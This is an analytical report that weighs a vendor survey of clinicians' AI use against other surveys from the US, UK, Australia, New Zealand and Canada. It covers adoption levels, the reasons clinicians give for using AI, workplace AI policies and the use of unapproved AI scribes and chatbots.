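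Recruitment is the most likely reason for the difference in how much people use AI. Wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap between 86% and 33%, although "often" is vague and someone who uses AI twice a week might not choose it. Heidi hasn't disclosed how Censuswide found its respondents. Pollsters commonly use online panels, whose members sign up in advance to answer surveys on many subjects, often for money, so they don't need to be interested in AI to take part.

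Paid panels have problems too. In *AAPOR Report on Online Panels*, Baker, Blumberg and colleagues (2010) advise against using volunteer panels when accurate estimates of population values are needed. Some members lie about themselves to qualify for more surveys. Bailey and Brick cite a study in which over 5% of the respondents from one panel claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. If Censuswide used such a panel, some of its 1,000 respondents may have falsely claimed to be NHS professionals. Its figures are probably more accurate for ordinary clinicians than the global figures, but they aren't a reliable benchmark.

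### What a large vendor survey can still show

Almost no survey obtains a perfect random sample, so it would be unfair to hold Heidi's to that standard. Bailey and Brick note that prominent American political polls often get responses from only 1% or 2% of the people they contact. They think contacting people at random still reduces the resulting bias but doesn't remove it. They also describe several good uses for non-probability samples, such as exploring a new topic or getting a general sense of a group before a more careful study.

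About 1,500 people told Heidi that they were using AI without guidance. This is more than enough to show that clinicians do this on a meaningful scale, unless a great many of the respondents misunderstood the question or weren't clinicians.

The survey is also a good source on people who already use AI heavily. Around 1,276 respondents had adopted scribes, and a random sample of the same size might have included far fewer. Only 56% of respondents felt confident that AI tools are safe and adequately regulated. If the survey mainly attracted enthusiasts, confidence among clinicians in general is probably no higher.

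Comparisons between groups of respondents can be more reliable than the overall percentages when a bias affects both groups equally, because it then cancels out. Daily use of AI was more common among Heidi's most experienced respondents than among its least experienced, but some or all of that gap could come from differences in who volunteered. A surgeon near retirement who volunteers for an online survey about AI may be much more unusual among her peers than a newly qualified doctor who does the same.

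Heidi could make the 83% much more informative by publishing separate figures for scribe users and other clinicians. Anyone with an independent estimate of how many clinicians use scribes could then adjust the overall figure. Some bias would remain, since the scribe users who answered may differ from those who didn't. In the eight evaluations that Baker and colleagues reviewed, adjusting web survey results generally reduced bias but only partly corrected it.

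## How many clinicians use AI, and for what

In Heidi's sample, 70% used AI scribes. Other surveys found much lower rates, from 19% of Australian GPs to 44% of American doctors. Estimates for AI of any kind range from 25% to over 80%. The surveys cover different countries, dates and professions, but much of the variation is due to researchers asking about different levels of adoption.

### Levels of adoption

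Suppose a GP hears in February that her practice has bought an AI scribe. She tries it on two patients in March, uses it every Friday in April, and by June records all her consultations with it. In a survey, she would count as aware of AI from February, as having used it from March, as a weekly user from April, and as a daily user by June. If asked which tasks she uses AI for, she might tick only note-writing.

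The gaps between these levels can be large even within one survey. Evans (2025), in *How AI is revolutionizing clinician workflows*, reported that 76% of the 2,206 clinicians in Elsevier's 2025 survey had used an AI tool, but only 48% had used one for work. A question can also combine a level with a task. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare professionals in Central and Eastern Europe, 44.4% used generative AI for clinical documentation at least weekly. That figure excludes anyone who only looks things up with it or drafts a letter with it once a month.

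The headline figure of 81% from the American Medical Association's 2026 survey combines awareness of AI with use of it. Between 15 January and 2 February, the association asked doctors which of 17 listed uses of AI they "currently incorporate" into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 72% picked at least one use, 19% had none, and 9% were uncertain which uses their practice offered. The association added the 72% to the 9% and labelled the total "awareness or use". In its executive summary, it described this total as "over 80%" of doctors who "currently use AI in a professional context". O'Reilly (2026), writing for the association's news service in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, called it an "81% use rate".

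The correct figure for use is 72%. The other 9% don't know what their practice offers, and they may not be aware of any AI tool, since their practice may not offer one.

AI use has still grown quickly among American doctors. The share with at least one use was 38% in 2023 and 48% in 2024. O'Reilly's statement that use has "more than doubled" since 2023 depends on the extra 9%, but 72% is 1.9 times 38%, so the exaggeration is small. (The association also added two uses to the list in 2026, which gave doctors slightly more chances to pick something.)

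### Weekly and daily use

For Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), the polling company Ipsos asked 203 American doctors and 152 nurses how often they used generative AI at work. It recruited them from online panels and surveyed them from 11 to 14 March. Of the doctors, 74% used it at least once a week, 52% used it daily and 9% never used it. The figures for nurses were 70%, 44% and 18%.

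A year earlier, 43% of doctors said they never used AI at work and 38% used it weekly. The samples are small, and even a random sample of 203 would have a margin of error of about six points. The 36-point rise in weekly use is much too big to be chance, although panel members may have become keener on AI faster than other doctors.

Doximity, an online network for American medical professionals with its own AI tools, surveyed 3,151 of its physician members in two waves. In March and April 2025, 47% used AI in their clinical practice, and between November 2025 and January 2026, 63% did. Doximity's overall figures, 54% for any use and 37% for daily use, combine the two waves, so both were already low when the second wave ended. In that wave, 74% of AI users used it daily, or about 47% of all doctors in the wave.

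O'Reilly repeated an estimate from OpenEvidence, whose AI tool answers doctors' medical questions, that 40% of American doctors use the tool every day. If so, its users would make up about 85% of the daily AI users in Doximity's second wave, which is hard to believe. OpenEvidence has a commercial interest in the number, and the JAMA Network, the association's family of journals, has a content agreement with the company.

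In Heidi's survey, 86% of clinicians used AI daily or several times a week. In the American Medical Association survey, 64% of doctors used it that often in their private lives, even with AI-assisted web searches included. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 74% of doctors used AI at least once a week.

The surveys differ much less on daily use. Among Heidi's respondents, 51% of the least experienced and 62% of the most experienced use AI daily, so the overall figure is probably in the fifties, close to the 52% of doctors in the Wolters Kluwer survey. Heidi's sample seems unusual mainly because so few people in it use AI rarely or never.

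| Survey | Who answered, and when | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Medical Association | 1,342 US doctors, January to February 2026 | At least one use, or uncertain what their practice offers | 81% |
| American Medical Association | The same doctors | At least one use in practice | 72% |
| Wolters Kluwer | 203 US doctors, March 2026 | Weekly use at work | 74% |
| Wolters Kluwer | 152 US nurses, March 2026 | Weekly use at work | 70% |
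| Wolters Kluwer | 203 US doctors, March 2026 | Daily use at work | 52% |
| Doximity | US doctors, November 2025 to January 2026 | Any current use in clinical practice | 63% |
| Doximity | 3,151 US doctors, both waves | Daily use | 37% |
| Firmin-Guion | 1,823 clinicians in 25 countries, May 2026 | Daily use or several times a week | 86% |

### General practice outside the United States

Academic researchers and professional bodies in other countries have mostly studied GPs, and have generally found less AI use than the American surveys did. Many of their figures are from 2025 and may be out of date, because adoption can double in a year.

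*General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,005 UK GPs in January 2025 through the professional network Doctors.net.uk. It asked whether they had ever purposely used generative AI to help with any aspect of clinical practice, so a single use was enough to count. Only 25% had, up from 20% a year earlier. Of these, 71% had used ChatGPT and 18% had used Heidi, which they had to write in because it wasn't among the options. GPs who think of a scribe as dictation software rather than generative AI may have answered "no", so the survey could have missed some scribe users.

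In the Nuffield Trust survey later that year, 28% of UK GPs used AI, and 57% of those used it for notes, or about 16% of all GPs. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher figure. Of the 598 GPs surveyed, 40% were using a scribe, on average in 60% of their consultations, and 53% of these users had Heidi. Part of the increase is probably real, but a survey about scribes is likely to attract GPs who are interested in them. The sample was also young, with 73% under 45 compared with about 57% of GPs in England.

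Another 23% of the GPs in that survey had used a scribe and stopped. Counting them raises the figure from 40% to 63%, not far below Heidi's 70%. Heidi said clinicians "have adopted" scribes, but it hasn't published whether that includes those who had stopped using them. If it does, Heidi's figure looks much less extreme.

*GPs' AI scribe use doubles in one year* (Wisbey, 2025) reports that 40% of respondents to a November 2025 poll by newsGP, the news site of the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners, were using AI scribes, up from 22% in August 2024. In a poll of 1,535 Australian GPs six months later, only 18.7% were. The Medical Republic's *How many GPs are actually using AI scribes?* (2026) attributes the difference to the wording of the questions. The college had asked about scribes "in your general practice", so a GP whose colleague used one could say yes. The question in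 the second poll was "Do you use an AI scribe for consulting?"

This explanation is plausible, but nobody has put both questions to the same GPs, and different kinds of people may have answered the two polls. In February 2025, 19% of members of the medical insurer Avant used scribes, which is closer to the lower figure. The American Medical Association's question about uses that doctors "incorporate into your practice" is ambiguous in the same way, because "practice" can mean a doctor's own work or the business where she works.

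If the lower Australian figure is right, scribe users are heavily overrepresented in Heidi's sample, 42% of which is Australian. If 18.7% of a population uses scribes but 70% of the sample does, users must be about ten times as likely to respond as non-users. This calculation assumes that GPs are typical of all clinicians, which they may not be, and that "have adopted" means current use.

Primary care doctors in New Zealand and Canada appear to use AI more than those in most other countries. *How AI is Helping with Physician Paperwork* (Zhang, 2026) draws on a 2025 survey by the Commonwealth Fund, an American health foundation. In that survey, 55% of primary care doctors in New Zealand and 46% in Canada used AI in some capacity, the two highest shares among the countries surveyed. The research company SSRS, which managed the fieldwork, and its local contractors contacted doctors by post,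 email and other methods. They presented the survey as being about doctors' working lives, so doctors with no interest in AI had less reason to ignore it than they would a survey about AI.

A separate New Zealand survey of 304 respondents gave a similar result for practices. The journalist Forbes reports in *Half of practices already use artificial intelligence tools, survey shows* that 52% of general practices used AI and 25% used it daily. A practice counts as using AI if even one of its doctors does, so one would expect a lower share of doctors than of practices. Since the shares were similar, the two surveys probably defined AI use differently.

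Canadian figures for AI scribe use depend partly on which doctors are counted. Zhang reported that 68% of Canadian doctors with access to AI scribes used them frequently, then wrote that "four in five physicians" in New Brunswick used the technology, without repeating the restriction. It probably still applies, because the note to her chart limits the figure to practices with access to AI tools. The CFPC (2026), the professional body for Canadian family doctors, put scribe use among doctors at 28%. Zhang also reported that 9.2% of family physicians were actively using scribes in August 2025, shortly after a national programme began handing out free licences.

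### Whether paperwork is the main reason

Heidi's strongest evidence that paperwork drives AI adoption is that 58% of respondents used AI mainly to save time on administration. A larger share, 88%, named documentation as their heaviest administrative task. If both are shares of the full sample, at least 30% of respondents found documentation the heaviest task but had another main reason for using AI or didn't give one.

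In the American surveys, more clinicians use AI to find or summarise medical evidence than to write notes.

| Survey | Medical evidence | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| American Medical Association | 39%, summaries of research and standards of care | 28%, billing codes, charts or visit notes |
| Wolters Kluwer, doctors | 54%, summarising literature or analysing data | 44%, AI scribes |
| Wolters Kluwer, nurses | 43%, summarising literature or analysing data | 29%, handoffs, discharge summaries or nursing notes |
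| Doximity, second wave | 35%, literature search | 29%, voice-based tools such as AI scribes |

The ranking of uses depends partly on how the researchers divided up the tasks. Besides the 28% for charts and visit notes, 30% of doctors in the American Medical Association survey used AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. A doctor with an AI scribe could have ticked either option or both. The association hasn't published the overlap, so the share using AI for some kind of clinical writing could be anywhere from about 30% to more than half. At the high end, writing would be well ahead of research summaries.

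Sponsors' commercial interests could also affect which options a survey offers. Wolters Kluwer sells UpToDate, a reference work doctors use to look up evidence, so it has reason to be interested in literature searches, as Heidi does in scribes. But three sponsors with different businesses got the same order, so the result is unlikely to be an artefact of any one questionnaire.

International results are similar, though the categories are harder to compare. Philips' *Future Health Index 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,011 doctors, nurses and physician assistants in ten countries online between February and April 2026. The most common use of AI, at 48%, was discussing ideas about work with a chatbot "buddy" such as ChatGPT. Transcribing clinical notes came second at 40%, followed by warnings about dangerous drug combinations (36%) and suggested diagnoses (32%). A "buddy" could help with almost anything,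 including paperwork, so it is hard to tell from the top figure why clinicians use chatbots.

Notes are the most common use of AI among UK GPs. Among the AI users in the Nuffield Trust survey, 57% used it for notes, 45% for professional development, 44% for administrative tasks and 28% to support clinical decisions. Blease and colleagues also found that documentation was the most common use, at 35% of users, but 27% had asked AI for possible diagnoses and 24% for treatment options. Neither survey reported looking up evidence separately, and some of it is probably included under professional development or clinical decisions.

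Heidi's account fits the American figures from 2024 better than those from 2026. In the American Medical Association's 2024 survey, 21% of doctors used AI for charts and visit notes and 13% used it for research summaries. By 2026, the share using it for research summaries had tripled, while the share using it for charts and visit notes had risen by seven points. Paperwork may well have first led many American doctors to use AI, but most of the newer growth has been in other tasks.

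These surveys count how many clinicians use AI, not how much each one uses it. A GP who records 20 consultations a day with a scribe counts the same as a colleague who looks up a treatment guideline twice a week. In the second Australian poll, 37% of scribe users recorded at least 80% of their consultations. If the surveys counted each use of AI, writing notes might well come first in every country, which would be a point in Heidi's favour.

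A sample with too many scribe users will exaggerate the importance of paperwork, because people who chose a tool for writing notes are likely to say they wanted to save time on notes. About 71% of the AI users in Heidi's survey had adopted scribes (70% of the sample divided by the 98% who had used AI). The same calculation gives between 39% and 48% in the American surveys, if charts and visit notes count as scribe use in the American Medical Association survey.

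Heidi hasn't published reasons for using AI separately for scribe users and other AI users. To illustrate how large the effect could be, suppose that 70% of scribe users and 30% of other AI users mainly want to save administrative time. These rates are invented, but they reproduce Heidi's overall result.

- If 70% of AI users have scribes, as in Heidi's sample, the overall share is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58%.
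- If 45% have scribes, as in the American surveys, it is 0.45 × 70% + 0.55 × 30% = 48%.

Saving time on administration would no longer be the main reason for a majority, but it could still be the most common one, since the other half would be split among several reasons. The effect would be smaller if the two groups differed less. Paperwork is probably a leading reason for using AI among clinicians generally, but most probably wouldn't put it first.

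Doctors' hopes for AI support this more moderate claim. When Doximity asked doctors what excited them most about AI's potential, 69% chose less administrative work, more than any other benefit. They could select several answers, however, and many of these doctors weren't yet using AI. When asked about particular tasks, 87% were interested in literature searches and 79% in voice-based documentation.

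### Why experienced clinicians might use it more

Among clinicians with at least 21 years in practice, 62% use AI daily, compared with 51% of those with five years or less. Heidi says the more experienced group adopted AI first because they had lost more time to paperwork. Firmin-Guion added that they also recommended it to colleagues most often.

Heidi hasn't published the size of either group. If each had only 150 people, an 11-point difference would be borderline statistically significant, even in a random sample. With 300 in each, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Mitchell reported heavier use among more experienced clinicians in Australia too, but those respondents are part of the same survey, so this isn't independent confirmation.

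Most other surveys show the opposite pattern or a mixed one. In the Doximity survey, AI use was highest among doctors aged 30 and under, at more than 61%, compared with 57% for those in their thirties and forties, 55% for those in their fifties, and less for those over 60. Blease and colleagues also found more use among younger GPs. Neither result directly contradicts Heidi's, because Heidi measured daily use, and older clinicians who use AI could use it more often even if there are fewer of them.

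Which age group uses AI most seems to depend a lot on the kind of tool. The Nuffield Trust found that GPs under 35 were the most likely to use AI tools they had obtained themselves (15%, compared with 8% of those aged 55 or over). But GPs aged 45 to 54 were more likely than those under 35 to use tools provided by their practice (15% compared with 11%). RCGP's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* reports that early-career GPs in the study's focus groups talked about using AI to learn about difficult topics. If younger clinicians prefer chatbots and older ones prefer scribes, a sample full of scribe users will make older clinicians look more enthusiastic about AI.

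The survey by Derksen and colleagues is the best test, since it covers scribes and records years of experience. Among GPs with up to five years' experience, 57% had ever used a scribe, compared with 69% of those with 6 to 15 years and 68% of those with 16 or more. The gap is about the same as Heidi's, but nearly all of it is between the first two groups. Use doesn't keep rising with experience, as it should if accumulated hours of paperwork were the cause.

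In the same survey, 70% of GPs who were partners in their practice had used a scribe, as had 69% of salaried GPs. Owning a practice, which may leave experienced clinicians free to buy what they like, therefore seems to make little difference in UK general practice. Scribe use varied more with the work GPs did. Among those who regularly did private work, 78% had used a scribe, compared with 55% of those who did none. Among GPs who trained other doctors, 79% had used one, compared with 55% of those who didn't. GPs who worked at least five clinical sessions a week were also more likely to have used one than those who worked fewer, perhaps because they had more notes to write.

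Trainees were the least likely to have used a scribe, at 53%. They may need a supervisor's permission, and some senior doctors prefer that they learn to write notes first. Rob Hosking, who chairs the Australian college's technology committee, told newsGP that junior doctors should establish their clinical thinking before they use tools to organise it.

When Derksen and colleagues adjusted for all these factors together, scribe use was no longer associated with experience or with being a trainee. Experience could still matter indirectly, since GPs need some of it to become trainers. But the result fits poorly with Heidi's idea that years of paperwork themselves explain the gap in its survey. The result applies only to GPs, though, and the gap could have another cause. For example, junior hospital doctors may use scribes less because scribes suit ward work less well than consulting-room work.

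The best evidence for Heidi's explanation is the study *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*. Among clinicians using a scribe, those with 11 to 20 years in practice cut their time in the health record by 15% per appointment, and those with more than 20 years cut it by 7%. Those with ten years or less showed no significant change. If experienced clinicians save more time with a scribe, they have more reason to use it every day, regardless of who started using one first. But the benefit was greatest in mid-career, and Heidi has published daily use only for the least and most experienced clinicians, so readers can't check whether daily use also peaks in mid-career.

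## Workplace policies and unapproved tools

If 83% of clinicians have no guidance on AI, most of their employers must have either written none or failed to pass it on. Other surveys differ wildly on how common this is. In one American survey, 6% of clinicians knew of no AI policy at work. In another from the same company three months later, 73% couldn't say that their organisation had published one. Much of the disagreement arises because clinicians can be in four different situations, and each survey asks about only some of them:

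- The employer has no policy. A nurse who uses ChatGPT to simplify a leaflet breaks no rule, because nobody has made one.
- The employer has a policy, but the clinician doesn't know about it.
- The employer has a policy, and the clinician works outside it by using a tool that the employer hasn't authorised.
- The employer supplies an approved tool, such as an AI scribe connected to the hospital's records.

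The same clinician can be in more than one of these groups. A doctor might write her notes with the AI scribe her hospital bought, then break hospital policy by asking ChatGPT about a diagnosis on her own phone.

### How many clinicians have a policy

Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI*, a report on unapproved tools, draws on a December 2025 online survey of 518 full-time staff at American hospitals and health systems. Only 6% of the 256 clinicians surveyed were unaware of any AI policies at their organisation. In Wolters Kluwer's March 2026 survey, however, only 27% of clinicians knew of a published policy (21% of doctors and 36% of nurses).

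The difference between the December and March results most likely comes from the wording of the questions, since hospitals can't have withdrawn their policies in three months. The December question, "How familiar are you with your organization's AI policies?", implied that the organisation had some. The five possible answers ranged from helping to write the policies to not being aware of any. The March question was only whether the organisation had a published policy.

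A nurse might remember an email telling staff not to type patients' names into ChatGPT. In December she could have said she was somewhat aware of the policies but unsure of the details, as 21% of the clinicians did. In March she would probably have answered "no" or "don't know", because an email isn't a published policy.

Wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Even without that 21%, Wolters Kluwer's December figures leave 73% of clinicians who said they knew at least the main policies. The respondents all worked full time for hospitals or health systems, which are more likely than small practices to employ lawyers and IT staff who write policies. Some may also have been reluctant to admit, in a survey about unauthorised tools, that they didn't know the rules.

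An independent study's result falls between these two. Carter (2026), in *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, asked 1,136 American nurses from a commercial online panel in June and early July 2026 whether their workplace had a policy on using AI in patient care. Of the nurses, 47% said yes, 32.5% said no and 20.5% didn't know. The 47% may be a little high because the sample had about twice the national share of managers, who are more likely to know about a policy.

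Carter's results also allow a rough estimate of the share of AI users who know of no policy, which is close to what Heidi's 83% seems to mean. In the previous year, 65.3% of the nurses used generative AI for work. Compared with nurses without a policy, the odds of use (users divided by non-users) were 1.95 times as high among nurses with one and 0.47 times as high among those who didn't know whether they had one. Together with the group sizes, these figures imply that about 76% of nurses with a policy used AI, along with 63% of those without one and 44% of those who didn't know.

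About 333 of the 742 users, or 45%, therefore knew of no policy, which is little more than half of Heidi's 83%. The gap is even wider on the strictest reading of the 83%, because some of the 333 nurses probably had a recommended tool or some informal guidance. However, the two surveys covered different countries and professions, and American hospitals may be ahead of employers elsewhere.

American doctors gave a similar answer in 2025. Pennic (2025), in *Doctors Are Using AI*, reported that 38% of those surveyed by Inlightened, a healthcare research platform, said their organisation had no guidelines on AI. Another three in ten thought their organisation was behind in developing them, which could mean it had some rules but not enough.

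Heidi's figure fits UK general practice better. In the January 2025 survey by Blease and colleagues, 85% of the 1,005 GPs said that their employer had not encouraged them to use generative AI in the past year, and 91% said that it had not prohibited it. At least 75% must have given both answers, so most employers had apparently left GPs to decide for themselves. (For the 44% who were partners in their practice, it isn't obvious who the employer is.)

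The result also depends heavily on whether "don't know" counts as having no guidance. In the March 2026 survey, 47% of doctors answered "no" and 32% "don't know", a total of 79%. Heidi's 83% is therefore plausible as the share of doctors who can't point to a written policy, but much less plausible as the share whose employers don't have one.

Asking employers directly would avoid this problem, but surveys that do so are small. Fierce Healthcare's *Health systems struggle to put AI governance policies in place* reported that in early 2024, 16% of 34 American health systems had a system-wide policy specifically on AI, and 19% covered it only in broader policies. By August 2026 health systems were using AI widely, but a survey of more than two dozen of their leaders for UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026) still found significant gaps in strategy, validation and testing.

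Two NHS hospital trusts have answered requests about their AI policies. In October 2025, DBTH (2025), which runs hospitals in Doncaster and Bassetlaw, said it would publish an AI policy within three months. It already had free access to AI through an NHS pilot, so it matches Heidi's headline. In August 2026, Salisbury NHS Foundation Trust (2026) answered a similar request with a generative AI policy that was due for review the next month. A researcher could count the policies by sending the same request to every NHS trust.

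Even clinicians who have a policy may not have learned how to use AI safely. In Philips' ten-country survey, reported in *AI in practice* (2026), 70% said training on AI tools at their organisation was unavailable, limited or inconsistent. More than half wanted help checking whether AI's recommendations are accurate, and half wanted to understand their legal liability. Among Carter's nurses, 50% had received formal training, compared with 5% of the UK GPs a year and a half earlier.

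### How many use unapproved tools

In the December 2025 survey, 17% of staff had used an AI tool that their organisation hadn't authorised, and another 40% had come across one without using it. Use was between 15% and 19% among both clinicians and administrators. Since 94% of clinicians used AI at least when their role required it, between 16% and 20% of the clinicians who used AI had used an unapproved tool.

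The true share of clinicians using unapproved tools is probably higher than reported, because people don't like admitting to breaking rules and many can't tell whether a tool is approved. Only about 14% of the doctors and nurses in the March 2026 survey knew of a published policy that lists approved and unapproved tools. A doctor whose hospital has never approved or rejected any AI tool could also reasonably say that she hasn't used an unapproved one.

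About 88 people in the December survey had used unapproved tools. Nearly half of them did it to work faster, and a third said their employer had no approved tool or the approved ones lacked features they wanted. Curiosity was a reason for 26% of the clinicians (10 to 13 people) and 10% of the administrators (four or five people). With so few people, the difference could be due to chance.

Supplying an approved tool wouldn't end unapproved use. Wolters Kluwer (2026) reported that among people with more than five years' experience who used unapproved tools, 23% did so because the tools worked better than the approved ones they already had.

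In a Philips survey, a much higher share of clinicians, 64%, said they turn to personal AI tools when workplace options don't meet their needs. The share ranged from 50% in Germany to 83% in Saudi Arabia, with the UK at 56% and the United States at 72%. These figures don't measure unapproved use, because many employers allow personal tools or have no rule about them. The statement is also conditional, so a doctor who is usually happy with her hospital's tools could agree with it. In the same survey, 65% said their use of AI tools supplied by their organisation had increased over the past year, so many employers were at least supplying tools.

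| Situation | Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | Carter, US nurses, 2026 | Workplace has no AI policy | 32.5% |
| No policy | Pennic, US doctors, 2025 | Organisation has no AI guidelines | 38% |
| No policy, or a policy they don't know | Wolters Kluwer, US doctors and nurses, March 2026 | "No" or "don't know" to a published policy | 73% |
| No policy, or a policy they don't know | Wolters Kluwer, US hospital clinicians, December 2025 | Not aware of any AI policies | 6% |
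| Use outside the policy | Wolters Kluwer, US hospital staff, December 2025 | Have used an unauthorised tool | 17% |
| Personal tools, allowed or not | Philips, ten countries, 2026 | Use them when workplace options fall short | 64% |
| Approved tool | Nuffield Trust, UK GPs, 2025 | Use a tool that their practice provides | 17% |

### How a tool gets into a clinic without approval

When a hospital buys software, its staff normally check the vendor's security, sign a contract about what the vendor may do with patients' data, and create accounts so they can see who uses the product. Some American health systems have a group that vets AI vendors and sets data policy, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*. A clinician can skip all of this by using a tool that the hospital doesn't need to buy, install or connect to its systems.

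Clinicians can sometimes use AI without an account. Bagla, Hanna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* that Google and Microsoft display their AI alongside ordinary web searches. OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers medical questions, allows a limited number of queries without an account and is free for verified American medical professionals.

Bagla and colleagues surveyed the staff who treat inpatients at a large American teaching hospital in August and September 2025. The hospital hadn't endorsed any AI tool, but 36 of the 54 who replied used one for clinical work, mostly for less than a quarter of their patients. Of those 36, 28 chose OpenEvidence and only four chose ChatGPT. None of the 18 non-users mentioned cost as a reason for not using AI. The survey covered just one hospital, but 77% of the staff replied, so people especially interested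 in AI probably didn't distort the result much.

A hospital's IT department can block a website on the hospital's computers, but not on a doctor's phone with its own data connection. The Swedish doctors in the study by Petersson and Holmén mostly used ChatGPT through personal accounts on private devices. One doctor removed the identifying details from a patient's history, examination findings and test results, then asked for possible diagnoses. Another entered complex radiology reports and had it turn them into letters that patients could understand.

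An AI scribe can enter a workplace in the same way and leave little trace. When a clinician pastes a finished note into the electronic health record, the log shows that she saved a note, as it would if she had typed it, so an IT department checking the log can't easily tell that another company has processed the conversation.

Clinicians often hear about these tools from each other. RCGP reported that GPs often have to choose tools based on colleagues' experience or direct marketing by AI companies. Use can grow quickly this way. *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) found that 52% of 1,004 UK GPs used generative AI in January 2026, about twice as many as a year earlier. Of these users, 67% used ChatGPT and 46% used Heidi, both of which have free versions.

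GPs in different jobs used AI for different tasks. Among the AI users in that survey, 49% of practice partners had it write notes during consultations, compared with 26% of locums, who work temporarily at different practices. Locums were more likely to ask it for possible diagnoses (47% compared with 21%). Perhaps partners can buy an AI scribe and connect it to their practice's records, while locums use whatever they have on their phones.

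In Canada, 79% of Heidi's users are on the free version, so adoption doesn't depend on employers' budgets. This figure doesn't measure how many use the tool without approval, because a clinic can ask its staff to use the free version and a doctor who runs her own practice can approve it herself. Paying users may also lack approval, since individuals can buy the paid version.

Official approval of Heidi also varies by place. The Medical Post reported that British Columbia's health authorities recommended it as one of six scribes. But Heidi was not on the list of nine prequalified vendors kept by Canada Health Infoway, a national body, or on Ontario's list of 18.

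### Who should choose the tools

Heidi argues that clinicians should lead because they know which tools save them time, and that hospitals that ignore their preferences risk losing staff. In an article for technology chiefs, Heidi advised hospitals to ask clinicians which AI tools they already use and what they get from them. It advised them to then ask vendors for peer-reviewed evidence of accuracy and proof that similar organisations have kept using the product. In the press release, Firmin-Guion quoted Heidi's head of legal affairs, Yass Omar, who wants employers to give guidance on privacy and safety that builds on what their staff are already doing.

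This is reasonable advice, but it relies partly on the article's poorly supported claim that 83% of clinicians lack guidance because they don't need a tool connected to the health record. Heidi hasn't published any results on why respondents had no guidance, and the simplest explanation is that their employers hadn't given them any.

History provides a better argument for Heidi's side. Rader and Brownstein (2026) recall in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility* that clinicians photographed wounds on their own phones and sent the pictures through messaging apps before hospitals had a secure way to share them. Clinicians also used apps for ward rounds and handovers long before hospitals built these functions into the health record. Rader and Brownstein, who work at Boston Children's Hospital, think hospitals should follow clinicians' lead and bring the tools clinicians choose into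 a safe environment.

Hospital IT and privacy officers reply that clinicians can judge only part of a tool. A GP can tell whether a draft note matches the consultation, but not where the vendor stores the data, who else can read it, or whether the vendor trains its models on it. A contract sets limits on all this, a security review checks whether the vendor can keep to them, and an audit trail lets the hospital find out later which patients a problem affected. A clinician who signs up alone accepts the vendor's standard terms, and her hospital may never learn that an outside company has its patients' data.

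Doctors' incentives strengthen this objection. Petersson and Holmén suggest that doctors get the benefits of unapproved tools immediately, while many of the legal and security risks build up slowly and fall on their employers. If so, even a conscientious doctor will tend to take more risk than her hospital would accept.

Wolters Kluwer argues for employer control with weaker evidence. It cites an IBM study in which 97% of organisations that had suffered an AI-related security incident lacked proper access controls for AI. Without the same figure for organisations that had no incident, this doesn't show that controls help. The report also ends by promoting Wolters Kluwer's own AI product to hospitals, so the company, like Heidi, recommends an approach to adopting AI that favours its own sales.

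Clinicians' best reply is that withholding approval doesn't stop people using AI and may only move the use onto their phones, where nobody can supervise it. A third of those using unapproved tools had no adequate approved one, which supports this view. Blease and colleagues also found that GPs whose employers had prohibited generative AI were more likely to use it than other GPs. This doesn't prove that bans increase use, because only 35 GPs reported a ban. Some employers may also have banned AI after finding out that their staff used it, and GPs who use AI have more reason to notice a ban.

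Other evidence suggests some clinicians do wait for permission. At the American teaching hospital, 7 of the 18 non-users gave the lack of hospital access or endorsement as a reason. Carter found that nurses who didn't know whether they had a policy had 38% lower odds of using AI than nurses who knew they had none, after adjusting for role, training and support at work. Having a policy made no clear difference. Unclear rules may therefore hold back the most cautious clinicians and leave the least cautious to try new technology first.

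Employers also seem to influence adoption more than Heidi's account suggests. Each extra point of supervisor support on Carter's five-point scale was associated with 42% higher odds of using AI, and UK GPs were more likely to use it if their employer had encouraged them. But the causation could be reversed, since nurses who already use AI may be more likely to ask for support and get it.

Rader and Brownstein add that hospitals have to keep the public's trust for decades, and that one well-publicised failure can discredit a technology for years. Their example is the NHS Federated Data Platform, which the American company Palantir supplies. NHS England credits it with about 110,000 extra patients treated in operating theatres, but roughly 60,000 people withdrew their records through the national data opt-out over about four months in 2026. The NHS bought the platform through official channels,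 though, so the example doesn't favour employer-led adoption and suggests that patients can distrust approved systems too.

The case for waiting for approval is strongest for AI scribes, because they take in everything a patient says. It is much weaker for looking up a rare side effect, which doesn't require any information about the patient. A hospital could allow such lookups immediately and begin its security reviews with the scribes its staff already use. It would have to ask staff which ones they use and promise not to punish anyone for answering honestly.

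## Official rules and when they arrived

A clinician whose employer has written nothing about AI still has rules to follow. A GP in Brisbane who opens a free account with an AI scribe must comply with privacy law, her state's law on recording conversations and the code of conduct that comes with her registration. Clinicians can therefore start using AI before one kind of rule arrives but after another. Laws on privacy and medical devices bind clinicians, employers or suppliers, usually without mentioning scribes. Professional guidance applies the existing duties of a doctor or nurse to a new tool. Employers write their own workplace policies, and Heidi's 83% figure seems to be mainly about those.

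### England

AI scribes were in use in English general practice before there was any national guidance on them. A practice in Walsall with over 8,000 patients has been piloting one since July 2024, according to NHS England's *Midlands leads the way on ambient voice technology* (2026). NHS England, which runs the health service there, issued its first guidance on scribes about nine months later, in late April 2025. The UK government presented the guidance as a way to encourage the use of scribes in hospitals and GP surgeries.

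HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025) reported that the guidance was for the people in charge of hospitals' information systems. NHS England asked them to appoint a clinical safety officer, assess the risks to patients' data and complete the documents for the DCB0160 safety standard. Under this standard, the organisation using the software writes down what could go wrong (a missing allergy, for example), how it will prevent that, and how it will monitor the tool afterwards.

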